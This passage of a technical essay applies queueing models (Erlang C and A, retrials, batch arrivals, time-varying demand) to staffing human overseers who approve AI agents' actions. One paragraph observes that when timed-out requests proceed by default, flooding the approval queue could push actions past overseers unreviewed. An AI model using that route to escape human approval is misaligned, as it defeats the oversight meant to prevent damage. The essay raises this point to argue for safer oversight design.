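However, no size makes merging safe for every mixture of calls. Smith and Whitt describe two single-server queues, each at 50% utilization, where the calls in one are much longer and rarer than in the other. After a merger, two long calls occasionally occupy both servers, and short calls pile up until one of the long calls ends. The average number of calls in the merged system grows without limit as the long calls become longer and rarer. *Sharing Servers in Non-Markovian Queueing Systems with Delay Objectives* (1988) counts the servers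 needed to meet each queue's waiting target and reaches a similar practical rule, that one team can efficiently serve several queues as long as their handling times aren't too different.

Approval requests and investigations may well be too different to share one queue in a small team. With the earlier mixture of 2-minute approvals (90% of requests) and 42-minute investigations, a team of five with one queue had a mean wait of about 8.3 minutes. If two overseers handle only approvals and the other three handle only investigations, the Allen–Cunneen approximation gives a mean wait of about half a minute for approvals and an hour and a half for investigations. The overall average rises to nearly 10 minutes, but nine requests in ten get an answer far sooner. In the pool of 50 at 40 erlangs, the mean wait for the same mixture is only about 8 seconds in a single queue, so there is little reason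 to split the pool.

Partial sharing often beats both arrangements. Under the best rule for the two-server example, each server handles its own kind of call but takes one of the other kind when its own queue is empty. The server for long calls also switches to short ones whenever three or more are waiting. The mean wait falls to 2.24 minutes for short calls and 10.03 for long ones, both shorter than with separate queues. Long calls would still wait less in a fully shared queue, at 6.15 minutes. In *Pooling is not the answer* (2009), the same researchers later looked for a rule that would beat full sharing for both kinds.

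Sharing can also have a drawback when the calls are alike but local knowledge matters. The Dutch motoring association ANWB considered linking four regional call centers. Van Dijk and van der Sluis report that the separate centers answered 73% of calls within 30 seconds. This rose to 98% if calls went to another region as soon as they had to wait, but then 60% of calls went to staff who knew the caller's region less well. If calls first waited up to 28 seconds for local staff, 96% were still answered within 30 seconds, and only 20% left their region.

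## Theory: agents that give up, go ahead or ask again

Erlang C assumes that every request stays in the queue until an overseer answers it. But designers usually set a timer, and when it runs out, the agent withdraws its request and does something else. Some agents also withdraw because they no longer need an answer. For example, a driverless car may withdraw its request if its lane clears while it waits.

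The Swedish telephone engineer Conny Palm extended Erlang's model to callers who hang up. In the same model applied to AI agents, each request has a patience time drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1/θ, and it leaves the queue if no overseer has opened it within that time. Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman proposed the name Erlang A for this model in *Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* (2002), where the A stands for abandonment.

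### Why an overloaded pool settles down

Erlang A changes only one of the balance equations. When requests are waiting, the number in the system falls because overseers complete requests, at rate Nμ, and also because each waiting request may give up, at rate θ:

λ · p(i) = (Nμ + (i + 1 − N)θ) · p(i + 1) for i = N and above

In Erlang C, the weights have a finite total only if ρ is below 1. Here the ratio of each weight to the one before it shrinks toward zero as the queue gets longer, so the total is finite at any load. Requests leave faster when the queue is longer, and at some length they leave as fast as new ones arrive.

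If Q requests are waiting on average and each gives up at rate θ, then

requests lost per hour = θ · Q

Q also equals the arrival rate times the mean wait W, because every request adds its own waiting time to the total. Dividing by λ gives

share lost = θ · W

where W averages over all requests, answered or not. If the mean wait is a tenth of the mean patience, a tenth of requests leave unanswered.

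In a clearly overloaded pool, the queue length can be estimated from the gap between demand and capacity. Suppose 400 requests an hour go to 30 overseers, who can complete 300. The other 100 must leave unanswered. With a mean patience of 6 minutes, each waiting request leaves at a rate of θ = 10 an hour, so the queue settles at about 100/10 = 10 requests. With a mean patience of 12 minutes, it settles at about 20. Doubling the patience therefore doubles the wait and saves almost no requests. Garnett and colleagues prove that in a large, understaffed pool, the share of requests lost approaches the shortfall in staff, which is a quarter here.

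### Forty overseers for forty erlangs

The model is easiest to solve when the mean patience equals the mean handling time, so that θ = μ. Each request then leaves at the same rate whether it is being handled or still waiting, as if there were unlimited overseers. The number of requests in the system therefore follows a Poisson distribution with mean R, however many overseers are on duty. Six minutes is a plausible patience, at least for a person. Callers to an Israeli bank had an average patience of 446 seconds, according to Mandelbaum and Zeltyn (2005) in *The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers*.

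With 40 erlangs of load and 40 overseers, any requests beyond 40 wait. For a Poisson variable with mean 40, the average excess over 40 is 40 times the probability of exactly 40, or 40 × 0.063 = 2.5. Waiting requests are lost at a rate of 10 an hour each, so the pool loses 25 an hour, or 6.3% of the 400 that arrive. Erlang C has no steady state for this pool.

The table shows the same 40 erlangs with more and fewer overseers.

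| Overseers | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Average queue | Leave unanswered | Unanswered per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7% | 2 s | 0.2 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 45 | 23% | 7 s | 0.8 | 2.0% | 8 |
| 40 | 52% | 23 s | 2.5 | 6.3% | 25 |
| 35 | 81% | 52 s | 5.7 | 14% | 57 |
| 30 | 96% | 91 s | 10.1 | 25% | 101 |

When N equals R and θ equals μ, the share lost is about 0.4/√R. A team of four with a load of 4 erlangs loses about 20%, and a team of 400 with a load of 400 erlangs loses about 2%. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn use a call center of the larger size to explain why staffing for the average load often gives decent results. About half of its callers get an answer at once, and the mean wait is 5 seconds. Square-root staffing still works in Erlang A, but β can now be zero or negative.

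### How a short queue hides lost requests

The manager of the 40-overseer pool sees two or three requests waiting, a mean wait of 23 seconds and overseers who are busy 94% of the time. In the pool of 43 where every request stayed until someone answered it, the mean wait was 65 seconds. The smaller pool has a shorter wait but leaves about 200 requests unanswered in an eight-hour shift.

A few abandoned requests shorten the queue a lot because they are abandoned when it is longest. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn give the example of 50 staff with 48 erlangs of one-minute calls. If all callers wait, the mean wait is 20.8 seconds. If callers are willing to wait two minutes on average, 3.1% hang up and the mean wait drops to 3.7 seconds. Turning away 3.1% of calls at random would only reduce the mean wait from 20.8 to 8.8 seconds.

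Measuring only the waits of answered requests adds a further distortion. Mandelbaum and Zeltyn point out that the best way to lower the average wait of answered calls is to answer the newest call first, which leaves the oldest ones to expire. For managers who insist on a single measure, they recommend the share of callers who give up. A pool of overseers can calculate this share only if its log records every timeout.

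Timers in software usually run for a fixed time, whereas exponential patience includes many requests that give up almost immediately. The difference matters. If every request waits exactly 6 minutes before leaving, the pool of 40 loses 2.1% of requests instead of 6.3%, but the mean wait rises from 23 seconds to 2.6 minutes. With a fixed timer of one minute, the pool loses 6.5% and the mean wait is 17 seconds, so a short timer hides losses just as well as random patience does. The pool stays stable with a fixed timer too. With 35 overseers and a 6-minute timer, it loses 12.5% of requests, exactly the shortfall in staff, and the mean wait is about 5 minutes. (The rule that the share lost equals θW holds only for exponential patience.)

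### What an unanswered request costs

Erlang A treats all lost requests alike, but the harm depends on what the agent does by default when a request times out. Several recent designs for agent software specify this default. In *Right to History* (2026), a timeout counts as a rejection. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets the organization choose between terminating the action and holding it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) calls for a "safe default" but leaves the choice of default to policy.

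| Timeout default | Cost of an unanswered request | Effect on the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Idle agent, and whatever it is blocking or holding | None if the request keeps its place; otherwise someone must restart the agent later |
| Cancel | Abandoned task, wasted work | Shorter, as in Erlang A |
| Go ahead | Any damage an overseer would have prevented | Shorter, as in Erlang A |
| Ask again | More waiting | The request comes back |

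If an agent stops but its request keeps its place in the queue, the timer has no effect on the queue, and Erlang C still applies to the pool. Canceling a task does little harm if the agent can easily repeat it, but serious harm if the agent is halfway through a database update.

These costs determine how many overseers to employ. *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (Koçağa, Armony and Ward, 2014) shows that the cost of waiting can be included in the cost of a lost request. If a lost request costs a and an hour of waiting costs w, the combined cost is a + w/θ per lost request, because requests wait a total of 1/θ hours for each one lost.

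When θ = μ, adding an overseer to a team of N prevents μP requests an hour from going unanswered, where P is the probability that more than N requests are present. Let k be the full cost of an unanswered request divided by the cost of the overseer's time to answer one. Adding an overseer is worth the cost as long as P exceeds 1/k. For a load of 40 erlangs, the cheapest number is 40 overseers if k is 2, 48 if k is 10, 55 if k is 100 and 61 if k is 1,000. If k is below 1, the cheapest number is zero, and the agents should not ask at all.

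The cost of letting an agent go ahead is the probability that an overseer would have refused, multiplied by the damage. An action with a 1% chance of destroying something worth 10,000 times the cost of a review has a k of 100. *A Unified Policy Architecture* lists permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process as examples of actions that need approval. Letting the agent go ahead with these by default would defeat the purpose of asking for approval.

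Under this default, the number of actions that escape review also depends on congestion. With the pool of 50, about 2 actions an hour go through unreviewed when 400 requests an hour arrive, and more than 100 do when 600 arrive. The actions are no safer than before, and whatever caused the extra requests may well have made them more dangerous. Anyone able to flood the queue could also use this to get an action past the overseers. No agent sits idle and no user complains of a delay, so the usual signs of understaffing are missing. Going ahead is therefore reasonable only for actions that are easy to undo, and even then the operator needs a count of how many went unreviewed.

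### Agents that ask again

An overloaded pool is stable in Erlang A because requests that give up never return. If every agent instead asks again until it gets an answer, the number of overseers has to exceed the offered load, as in Erlang C, because every request must eventually be answered. The queue may look short, but it leaves out the agents that have timed out and will ask again. These agents form a second, invisible queue, which queueing theorists call the orbit (Phung-Duc, 2019, *Retrial Queueing Models*).

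Repeated requests also inflate measured demand. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 85% of emergency callers who get a busy signal redial immediately. Suppose that 85% of unanswered requests come back to the pool of 30, which gets 400 new requests an hour and can complete 300. If T is the total number of requests per hour, then

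T = 400 + 0.85 × (T − 300)

which gives T = 967. The log shows 97 erlangs of demand when the agents have only 40 erlangs of new work. A planner who staffs for 97 will hire more than twice as many people as the pool needs. A planner who knows the true load but assumes that unanswered requests disappear will hire too few. Under that assumption, 40 overseers seem to offer a mean wait of 23 seconds, but if every agent asks again, the backlog grows without limit.

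Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, examine the second mistake at call centers in Missouri that interview applicants for food benefits. Most callers who hang up still need the interview and call back, and one applicant called ten times in three days. For a center with 52 staff and about 2,900 calls a day, they estimate that only about 620 of those calls came from new applicants. Getting the mean wait under a minute would take 194 staff according to their model, but 125 according to Erlang A.

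The direction of that result is convincing, but the size of the gap is less certain. The centers did not track redials, so Daw and colleagues assumed a range of plausible values for how callers give up and call back, and chose the number of new applicants that best matched the observed waiting times across that range. Part of the extra staff is needed because their model also includes callers who got through but have to call again to supply documents or renew their benefits. At another of the four centers, the two models gave the same number of staff.

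For agents that pause for a long time before asking again, *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) describes an approximation. The planner guesses the total request rate, works out how many requests time out, adds the returning requests to the new ones and repeats until the total stops changing. With 42 overseers, 400 new requests an hour, θ = μ and agents that always ask again, the total is about 430 requests an hour. But software can retry within seconds, and Phung-Duc reports that treating repeats as a separate random stream causes large errors when they come quickly. As the pause shrinks to zero, the model becomes an ordinary queue in which every request waits, so Erlang C suits agents that retry immediately better.

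### Congestion that outlasts its cause

Repeated requests do the most damage when they create extra work, a pattern engineers know from computer networks. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A disturbance cuts its capacity to 600, so some requests fail, and the retries push the load to 1,400. The system remains overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000. Huang and colleagues attribute four of fifteen major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to failures that sustain themselves in this way.

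A pool of overseers can get stuck like this if agents send copies of their requests. Suppose 50 overseers receive 400 new requests an hour. If a fault keeps them from working for ten minutes, about 67 requests pile up. If each agent asks only once and waits, the pool clears the backlog in about 40 minutes.

Now suppose each agent sends another copy after every five minutes of waiting, the copies stay in the queue, and overseers spend the usual six minutes on each. By the end of the fault, about 100 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 12 minutes. Every agent sends at least two copies, so at least 800 requests an hour arrive for a team that can complete 500. The queue keeps growing after the fault ends, even though the same team easily handled the same agents before it.

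If the agent withdraws its old request whenever it sends a new one, the overseers do no extra work and the pool recovers, but the agent loses its place in line. It is better for the queue to attach each repeat to the original request, so that the repeat adds no work and the agent keeps its place.

### Agents that cannot ask while they wait

In the models so far, requests arrive at the same rate however many agents are waiting. But an agent that stops until it gets an answer can't ask anything else, so the more agents are waiting, the fewer are left to send new requests. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design for personal AI agents in which the software pauses the agent at the action that needs permission.

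Queueing theorists call this a finite-source model, or the machine-repair model, after mechanics who look after a fixed number of machines. With K agents, each sending ν requests per hour of work, the arrival rate is (K − i)ν when i of them are waiting or getting help. The queue can't grow without limit because it can't contain more requests than there are agents.

For example, one overseer might look after five agents that each work for 24 minutes on average before they need help, which again takes 6 minutes. Then ν is 2.5 an hour and μ is 10. If the agents never stopped working, they would send 12.5 requests an hour, more than the overseer can handle. If the state with no requests has a weight of 1, the next weight is 5 × 2.5/10 = 1.25, the one after that is 1.25 × 4 × 2.5/10 = 1.25, and the rest are 0.94, 0.47 and 0.12. They add up to 5.02, so the overseer is free 1/5.02 = 20% of the time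 and completes 8 requests an hour. Since each working agent sends 2.5 requests an hour, 8/2.5 = 3.2 agents are working on average.

| Agents | Overseer busy | Agents working | Agents stopped | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 2.2 | 0.8 | 3 min |
| 5 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.8 | 7 min |
| 10 | 99% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 30 min |
| 20 | 100% | 4.0 | 16.0 | 90 min |

One overseer can keep at most μ/ν = 4 of these agents working, however many there are. Beyond about ten agents, each one added increases the number idle by one. The overseer's workload looks the same with 10 agents as with 20, so an operator who watches only utilization won't notice the extra idle agents.

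In the running example, the effect is small with 200 agents. If the operator doubles their number to 400 but keeps five overseers, the overseers can still complete only 50 requests an hour, which is enough to keep 250 agents working. The other 150 are stopped, and each request waits nearly three hours.

Whether demand limits itself like this depends on how the software handles a pending request. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent waiting for approval of a risky step can go on with other tasks. This keeps agents productive during short waits, but they can send further requests while the first is still pending. Timeouts that cancel a task or let the agent go ahead have a similar effect, because the agent returns to work and will soon send another request.

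## Theory: uncertain request rates and surges that hit many agents at once

Erlang C and Erlang A assume that requests arrive independently and at a known rate. Agents' requests can break these assumptions. The rate may be uncertain when the operator plans the shift, so a day planned for 400 requests an hour may bring 460 an hour all day. Requests from different agents may also be correlated, so that when one agent asks for help, others are more likely to ask in the next few minutes or hours. Requests may also come in batches, with many arriving almost at once.

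Agents that run copies of one model and use the same tools could do all of these things. A model update that makes every copy more cautious would raise the request rate for as long as the update is in use. If a website changes its checkout page, each agent gets stuck the next time it tries to buy something there, so the requests trickle in over an afternoon. If a login service fails, every agent using it stops at once. Driverless cars share streets as well as software, and a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 led many of Waymo's cars to ask for help at about the same time.

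Uncertain rates and surges both cause overdispersion, meaning request counts vary more than they would in a Poisson process with a known rate. The usual measure is the variance of the count divided by its mean, which is 1 for a Poisson process. An operator can narrow down the cause by counting requests over windows of different lengths. Suppose an average of 400 requests arrive per hour. If they arrive singly, but the rate differs from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 15%, the ratio is 10 for hourly counts and only 1.15 for one-minute counts. If the rate is constant but requests always arrive ten at a time, the ratio is 10 for both.

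Even a tiny correlation between agents matters in a large pool. If 2,000 agents together send 400 requests an hour and that rate varies by 15%, the hourly counts of any two agents have a correlation of about 0.0045. That is too small to notice by comparing two agents' logs, but across about two million pairs it makes the variance of the total ten times what it would be if the agents were independent.

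### Staffing for an uncertain load

Suppose the offered load is itself random, with mean R and coefficient of variation c (its standard deviation divided by its mean), and stays the same throughout a shift. With unlimited overseers, the number of requests in hand would have a variance of R from random arrivals plus c²R² from the uncertain load. Its standard deviation is therefore

√(R + c²R²)

The table compares this spread with the √R of a known load, for c = 0.15.

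| Mean offered load | Spread, load known | Spread, load uncertain | Uncertain spread as share of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 erlangs | 2.0 | 2.1 | 52% |
| 40 erlangs | 6.3 | 8.7 | 22% |
| 400 erlangs | 20 | 63 | 16% |
| 4,000 erlangs | 63 | 603 | 15% |

Merging teams averages out random arrivals but not a shock that all the teams share, so the spread never falls below 15% of the load, however large the pool. The two sources of variation are equally large when the load R is 1/c², which is 44 erlangs here and would be 400 erlangs if the uncertainty c were 5%.

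The merged pool's spread depends heavily on whether the teams' uncertainties have a common cause. If ten teams each have a load of 4 erlangs with an independent 15% uncertainty, the merged pool has a spread of 6.6, barely more than if the load were known. The spread is 8.7 only if all ten loads rise and fall together.

Square-root staffing becomes riskier as pools grow, because its margin shrinks relative to the load. With β = 0.5 and a normally distributed load, the load exceeds the number of overseers in 5% of shifts for a team of five with an average load of 4 erlangs. For a pool of 410 with an average load of 400 erlangs, this happens in 43% of shifts. In those shifts, if every request waits until it is answered, the queue grows until the shift ends.

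Harrison and Zeevi (2005), in *A Method for Staffing Large Call Centers Based on Stochastic Fluid Models*, take the opposite approach to Erlang's. They ignore the randomness of individual arrivals and treat the load as the only uncertainty. The problem then resembles that of a newsvendor who must buy papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. As in Erlang A, another overseer is worth the cost as long as the chance of needing one exceeds 1/k, where k is the full cost of an unanswered request relative to the overseer's time to answer it. Here that is the chance that the load exceeds the number on duty, so the cheapest number of overseers, N, is the one for which

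P(load > N) = 1/k

In Harrison and Zeevi's example, a call center has one-minute calls and a mean load of 100 erlangs. Each day is busy or quiet with equal probability, and the load also rises and falls during the day. An employee costs $240 a day and could answer 480 calls, which would cost the center $960 if lost, at $2 each. So k is 960/240 = 4, and the center should have enough staff for all but the busiest quarter of the time, which takes 115 people. Harrison and Zeevi also simulated 1,000 days for each staffing level and found that the cheapest number was 116, with a total cost of $31,060 a day. With a constant load of 100 erlangs, the cheapest number was 105, and the total cost was $26,639 a day. Exact staffing matters less when the load is uncertain, because costs change little near the optimum.

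The next table is for agents, with k set at 10 and the uncertainty again at 15%. It gives the cheapest number of overseers calculated in three ways: assuming the load is known (Erlang A with patience equal to handling time), using the newsvendor rule, and accounting for both random arrivals and an uncertain load.

| Mean offered load | Load known | Newsvendor rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 erlangs | 48 | 48 | 51 |
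| 400 erlangs | 426 | 477 | 481 |

At 400 erlangs, the newsvendor rule comes within four people of the full calculation, while assuming a known load leaves the team 55 people short. At 40 erlangs, both methods leave it three short. Merging ten pools of 40 erlangs into one pool of 400 would reduce the staff needed by 54 if the load were known, but by 29 if a common shock makes the load uncertain.

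Koçağa and colleagues prove that a form of square-root staffing works in large centers if the uncertainty in the rate is about the same size as ordinary random fluctuation. They also report that Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi found that a newsvendor rule performs extremely well if the uncertainty is larger than that (*Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty*). Whitt also studied staffing with uncertain rates in 2006.

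To estimate c, an operator can compare forecasts with actual counts over many shifts. If the forecast is 400 requests an hour and the errors have a standard deviation of 63, their variance is about 4,000. Random arrivals account for 400 of that. The remaining 3,600 corresponds to a standard deviation of 60, which is 15% of 400, so c is about 0.15.

Harrison and Zeevi expect a center with uncertain demand to be clearly overstaffed or clearly understaffed most of the time, even if its managers choose the best possible number of staff. They base this on conversations with people in the industry and say they have no hard evidence. But it follows mathematically when demand is very uncertain and the operator can't change the number of people on duty at short notice.

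### Sending the excess elsewhere

An operator can also pay an outside firm to take some requests once the load becomes clear. Koçağa and colleagues analyze a call center that sets its own staffing at least a week ahead and pays a vendor a fee for each call it passes on. Under their policy, the center staffs by a square-root rule and sends new calls to the vendor whenever the number of calls already in the system reaches a threshold. The policy performed well in their numerical tests, even with far more uncertainty than their proof covers. Using both kinds of staff makes sense only if the vendor's fee is higher than the cost of answering a call in-house but lower than the cost of losing the call.

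A vendor that answers overflow requests caps the cost of a shortage, so the operator needs fewer people of its own. Suppose the mean load is 400 erlangs with a 15% uncertainty, and an unanswered request costs 100 times as much as the overseer's time to answer it. The operator then needs 540 overseers by the newsvendor rule. If a vendor will answer requests for three times the in-house cost, the operator needs only 426 overseers and sends the vendor about 3% of its requests on average.

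The vendor must be ready for much more than the average load. In the busiest 2% of shifts, the load is 520 erlangs or more, so the vendor needs at least 94 people free for this one client. Koçağa and colleagues assume that the vendor always has enough capacity. They expect its demand to be steadier than any single company's because it combines many companies' calls. Combining calls steadies demand if the companies' busy days are unrelated. But if the companies' agents all run the same model, a bad update could make every company turn to the vendor on the same day.

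Call centers have also been reluctant to hand over control to vendors. Koçağa and colleagues cite a 2006 survey of 279 call-center professionals in which only 7.9% used a vendor for most or all of their calls. Outsourcing approvals would be even harder, because an outside overseer needs access to the agent's logs and the authority to decide.

### Requests that arrive in batches

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2020) study a proposed support system for driverless cars in which tasks arrive in batches. When a car approaches a situation it can't interpret, software simulates many ways the next few moments could go. Each remote operator looks at one simulated scene and chooses a path, and the car uses the answer that fits what happens. Several operators may judge the same scene to make the answer more reliable. One car's request therefore creates a batch of perhaps hundreds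 of tasks. The same mathematics applies if hundreds of cars each send one request at the same moment.

Their main theorem approximates the queue when batches are large. In this approximation, the number of tasks in the system, divided by the batch size, jumps when a batch arrives and falls smoothly until the next one. It falls at a constant rate while tasks outnumber operators, and in proportion to the number of tasks left once every task has an operator.

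The number of operators has to grow in proportion to the batch size. A batch of 500 tasks needs twice as many operators as a batch of 250, because the whole crowd arrives together and no quiet period elsewhere offsets it. More frequent batches of the same size are cheaper to handle, since their peaks rarely coincide. For batches of n requests and exponential handling times, the spread of the number in hand is

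√(R(n + 1)/2)

which is √R when n is 1. With 40 erlangs arriving in batches of ten, the spread is 14.8 instead of 6.3.

*How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019), an earlier version of a related paper, warns against two shortcuts. Treating the batches as a higher rate of single requests leads to severe understaffing, while working out the staff for one request per batch and multiplying by the batch size leads to overstaffing. For the 40 erlangs in batches of ten, with the same β as the pool of 50, the first shortcut gives 50 overseers, the second about 72, and the formula for the spread about 63.

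Merging still helps if batches stay the same size as the pool grows. At 400 erlangs with batches of ten, the spread is 47, or 12% of the load, down from 37% before merging. But if one fault stops the same share of all agents, the batch grows with the pool. At 400 erlangs with batches of 100, the spread is 36% of the load, so merging barely reduces it.

Batches can also cause waiting in a pool that is idle most of the time. Suppose 100 requests arrive together once an hour at a pool of 50 overseers, and each takes 6 minutes. Utilization is only 20%, yet half the requests wait, and the last ones wait about 6 minutes. If the same requests arrived singly and at random, almost none would wait. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025), in the journal version of *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches*, prove that large batches can cause substantial waiting even when utilization is low.

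### How many operators for driverless taxis?

*Beyond Safety Drivers* applies the theory to a city's fleet of driverless taxis. It assumes that each taxi drives 70,000 miles a year, as New York taxis did, and needs help once every 5,205 miles, the rate at which GM Cruise's test cars disengaged in San Francisco in 2018. Each task takes one minute, and all operators may be busy at once at most 0.1% of the time. Daw and colleagues plot the required staff against fleet size for batches of about 100, 250 and 500 tasks.

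Small fleets with large batches need more operators than there are taxis. Once the fleet reaches about 1,000 taxis, even batches of 500 need no more than one operator per taxi. The number of operators needed is proportional to batch size, so at 1,000 taxis, batches of 250 need at most 500 operators and batches of 100 need at most 200. The number of operators per taxi keeps falling as the fleet grows further.

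At the limit of 1,000 operators for 1,000 taxis, the operators would still be idle 98% of the time. Assuming a 12-hour shift, the fleet would ask for help about twice an hour, in batches of 500 one-minute tasks, which would keep about 16 operators busy on average.

With far more cars, the batches overlap and the operators are busier. Daw and colleagues estimate that all the traffic in the New York area at its peak hour, 9.33 million vehicles, would need 27.1 operators for each task in a batch. With batches of 100 tasks, that is 2,710 operators, who are busy 87% of the time. Los Angeles has about twice the annual mileage of Minneapolis but needs only 1.8 times as many operators. These city estimates use Waymo's 2018 rate of one disengagement per 11,154 miles, which probably understates demand because Waymo's cars can also ask for advice without disengaging.

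All these calculations assume that cars request help independently. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, considers what happens if they don't. His earlier work used Erlang C to estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every vehicle were automated, assuming one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in the Boston area at a typical moment. If a government jammed their wireless links or closed roads on their digital maps, and all of them needed a remote operator, Boston alone would need more operators than he had estimated for the whole country.

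The actual gap would be wider, because most of the 19,072 would be off duty. If each works 40 hours a week, about 4,500 are on duty on average, or one for every 32 cars in Boston. At five minutes per car, they would clear the queue in under three hours, but driving a car home would take much longer than five minutes. No operator would staff for such an extreme case, so the cars need a safe way to stop and wait without help.

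### Recovering from a surge

Most surges are smaller. Suppose a fault makes 500 agents ask for help at once, on top of the usual 400 requests an hour. A pool that has saved staff by merging has less spare capacity, so it takes much longer to clear the backlog.

| Overseers | Spare capacity (requests an hour) | Time to clear 500 | Longest wait | Total extra waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5 hours | 60 min | 1,250 hours |
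| 45 | 50 | 10 hours | 67 min | 2,500 hours |
| 43 | 30 | 17 hours | 70 min | 4,170 hours |
| 42 | 20 | 25 hours | 71 min | 6,250 hours |

The longest wait is nearly the same in every row, because it depends on total capacity. But delays last longer with fewer overseers. About 2,000 later requests wait behind the surge with 50 overseers, and nearly 7,000 with 43. For a backlog of B requests and spare capacity of s requests an hour, the total extra waiting is B²/(2s), so doubling the surge quadruples the extra waiting.

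Merging teams speeds recovery only when the surge is local. If all 500 requests went to one separate team of five with spare capacity for 10 an hour, the team would need 50 hours to clear them, while the merged pool of 50 people would need five hours. But if ten such teams each got 50 extra requests, every team would clear them in five hours, the same time the merged pool would take. If the operator has used the merger to cut staff from 50 to 43, a fault that affects every team's agents takes longer to recover from than it did before, because the smaller pool has less spare capacity.

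The table assumes that new requests keep arriving at the usual rate and that surge requests take the usual 6 minutes. Either assumption could be wrong in practice. If the pool serves 2,000 agents and a quarter of them are stopped, the rest send only about 300 requests an hour at first, so the backlog clears in about three and a half hours with 50 overseers and about seven with 43. Requests with a common cause may well be equally difficult. If they all take 12 minutes, recovery at the usual arrival rate takes 10 hours with 50 overseers and 33 with 43.

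### Comparing the remedies

To clear the surge within an hour, the operator would have to keep 90 overseers on duty, though ordinary work amounts to only 40 erlangs. The operator could instead call in reserves, slow the agents down or answer identical requests together. The estimates below again assume 400 new requests an hour and 6 minutes per request, except where a remedy changes these figures.

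| Remedy | Recovery with 50 overseers | Recovery with 43 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 hours | 17 hours | Long delays |
| Ten reserve overseers | 2.5 hours | 3.8 hours | Paying people to be available |
| Halving new requests | 1.7 hours | 2.2 hours | Postponed work |
| One answer for 450 identical requests | 33 minutes | 1.8 hours | A mistake affects 450 agents |

Reserves help most when a pool has little spare capacity. Ten extra people more than quadruple the spare capacity of the pool of 43. Reserves also have to arrive quickly. If they take an hour to start, recovery takes 3 hours with 50 overseers and 4.6 hours with 43. People who normally do other, interruptible work are cheaper to keep in reserve than people who only wait, but they need enough practice to judge requests well.

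Slowing the agents takes no overseer time, but the postponed work still has to be done. If the agents all resume at once when the queue clears, they may cause another surge, so the operator should let them back gradually. Slowing works best when scheduling causes the batch, as when hundreds of agents all start a task on the hour. Spreading their start times over the hour removes the surge with almost no downside. Daw and colleagues found a similar opportunity in their 2025 paper on Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City, where cases reached the tracers in batches. They found significant benefits from the city's decision to hire more tracers than national guidelines recommended, and they suggest that a better arrival pattern from the public health data system could have improved the operation further.

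Answering identical requests together is the only one of these remedies that reduces the amount of work. The estimate in the table assumes that an overseer spends half an hour on the shared question, five times as long as usual, and that 50 unrelated requests must still be answered one by one. The danger is that requests with the same wording may have different stakes. If a payment service fails and 450 agents ask whether to try again, "yes" may be right for most of them but charge some customers twice. The overseer can check a sample of the requests first, apply the answer only to actions that are easy to undo, and leave the rest in the queue.

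## Theory: demand that rises and falls through the day

Agents that work alongside people in an office will mostly ask for help during office hours. An operator can forecast this daily rhythm, unlike a sudden fault, and schedule more overseers for the busy hours. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) gives the example of a financial-services call center that receives few calls before dawn and about 2,000 an hour by 9 a.m. At 6 minutes per call, the 9 a.m. load is 200 erlangs.

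Erlang C assumes a constant arrival rate, so planners have to adapt it. Many commercial staffing packages average the forecast over each half-hour, put that average into the formula and calculate the smallest team that meets the target. They treat each half-hour as if it were unaffected by the one before. Researchers call this method SIPP, for "stationary independent period by period". A variant called SIPP Max uses the highest arrival rate in each half-hour instead of the average. The pointwise stationary approximation (PSA) applies the formula to the arrival rate at each instant.

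These methods work well if handling times are short and few requests have to wait. With 40 erlangs of work, the pool of 50 recovers from a disturbance within minutes, so its queue settles within each half-hour. At 48 erlangs the queue takes hours to settle, so its length in one half-hour depends on what happened in earlier ones.

### Where the half-hour method fails

SIPP can schedule too few overseers even when requests take only 6 minutes to handle, if the arrival rate changes fast. Suppose 600 requests an hour have been arriving for some time, and over the next half-hour the rate falls steadily to 200. SIPP staffs for the average of 400 and puts 50 overseers on duty. But about 60 requests are in progress when the half-hour begins, so ten of them have no overseer. SIPP Max avoids this by staffing for 600 an hour throughout, though many overseers are idle by the end.

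Overload causes a worse failure, because the resulting queue carries over into later periods. Green and colleagues imagine the financial-services center with a fixed staff of 180, who together can complete 1,800 calls an hour, and callers who never hang up while waiting. More than 1,800 calls an hour arrive from 7:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m. Adding up the excess shows that the wait peaks at about 42 minutes in the early afternoon and the queue empties at about 5 p.m., give or take half an hour. SIPP treats the center as stable from 2:30 on because the arrival rate is below capacity, although callers are still waiting behind the backlog.

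Green, Kolesar and Soares (2001), in *Improving the Sipp Approach for Staffing Service Systems That Have Cyclic Demands*, tested the method on demand that follows a sine wave. They found it inaccurate under conditions that match many real operations. With its staffing levels, the share of requests that had to wait could miss the target during "a significant fraction of the cycle".

SIPP also gets the timing of the load wrong when handling times are long. A two-hour review that starts at the day's peak still occupies an overseer long after new requests have declined.

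### The load follows the requests

To find out how many overseers the work needs at time t, suppose again that there are unlimited overseers, so no request waits. A request that arrived u hours ago is still in hand if its handling time S is longer than u. Adding up the requests from every earlier moment, each weighted by the probability that it is still in hand, gives the average number in hand:

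m(t) = ∫ λ(t − u) · P(S > u) du, for u from 0 to infinity

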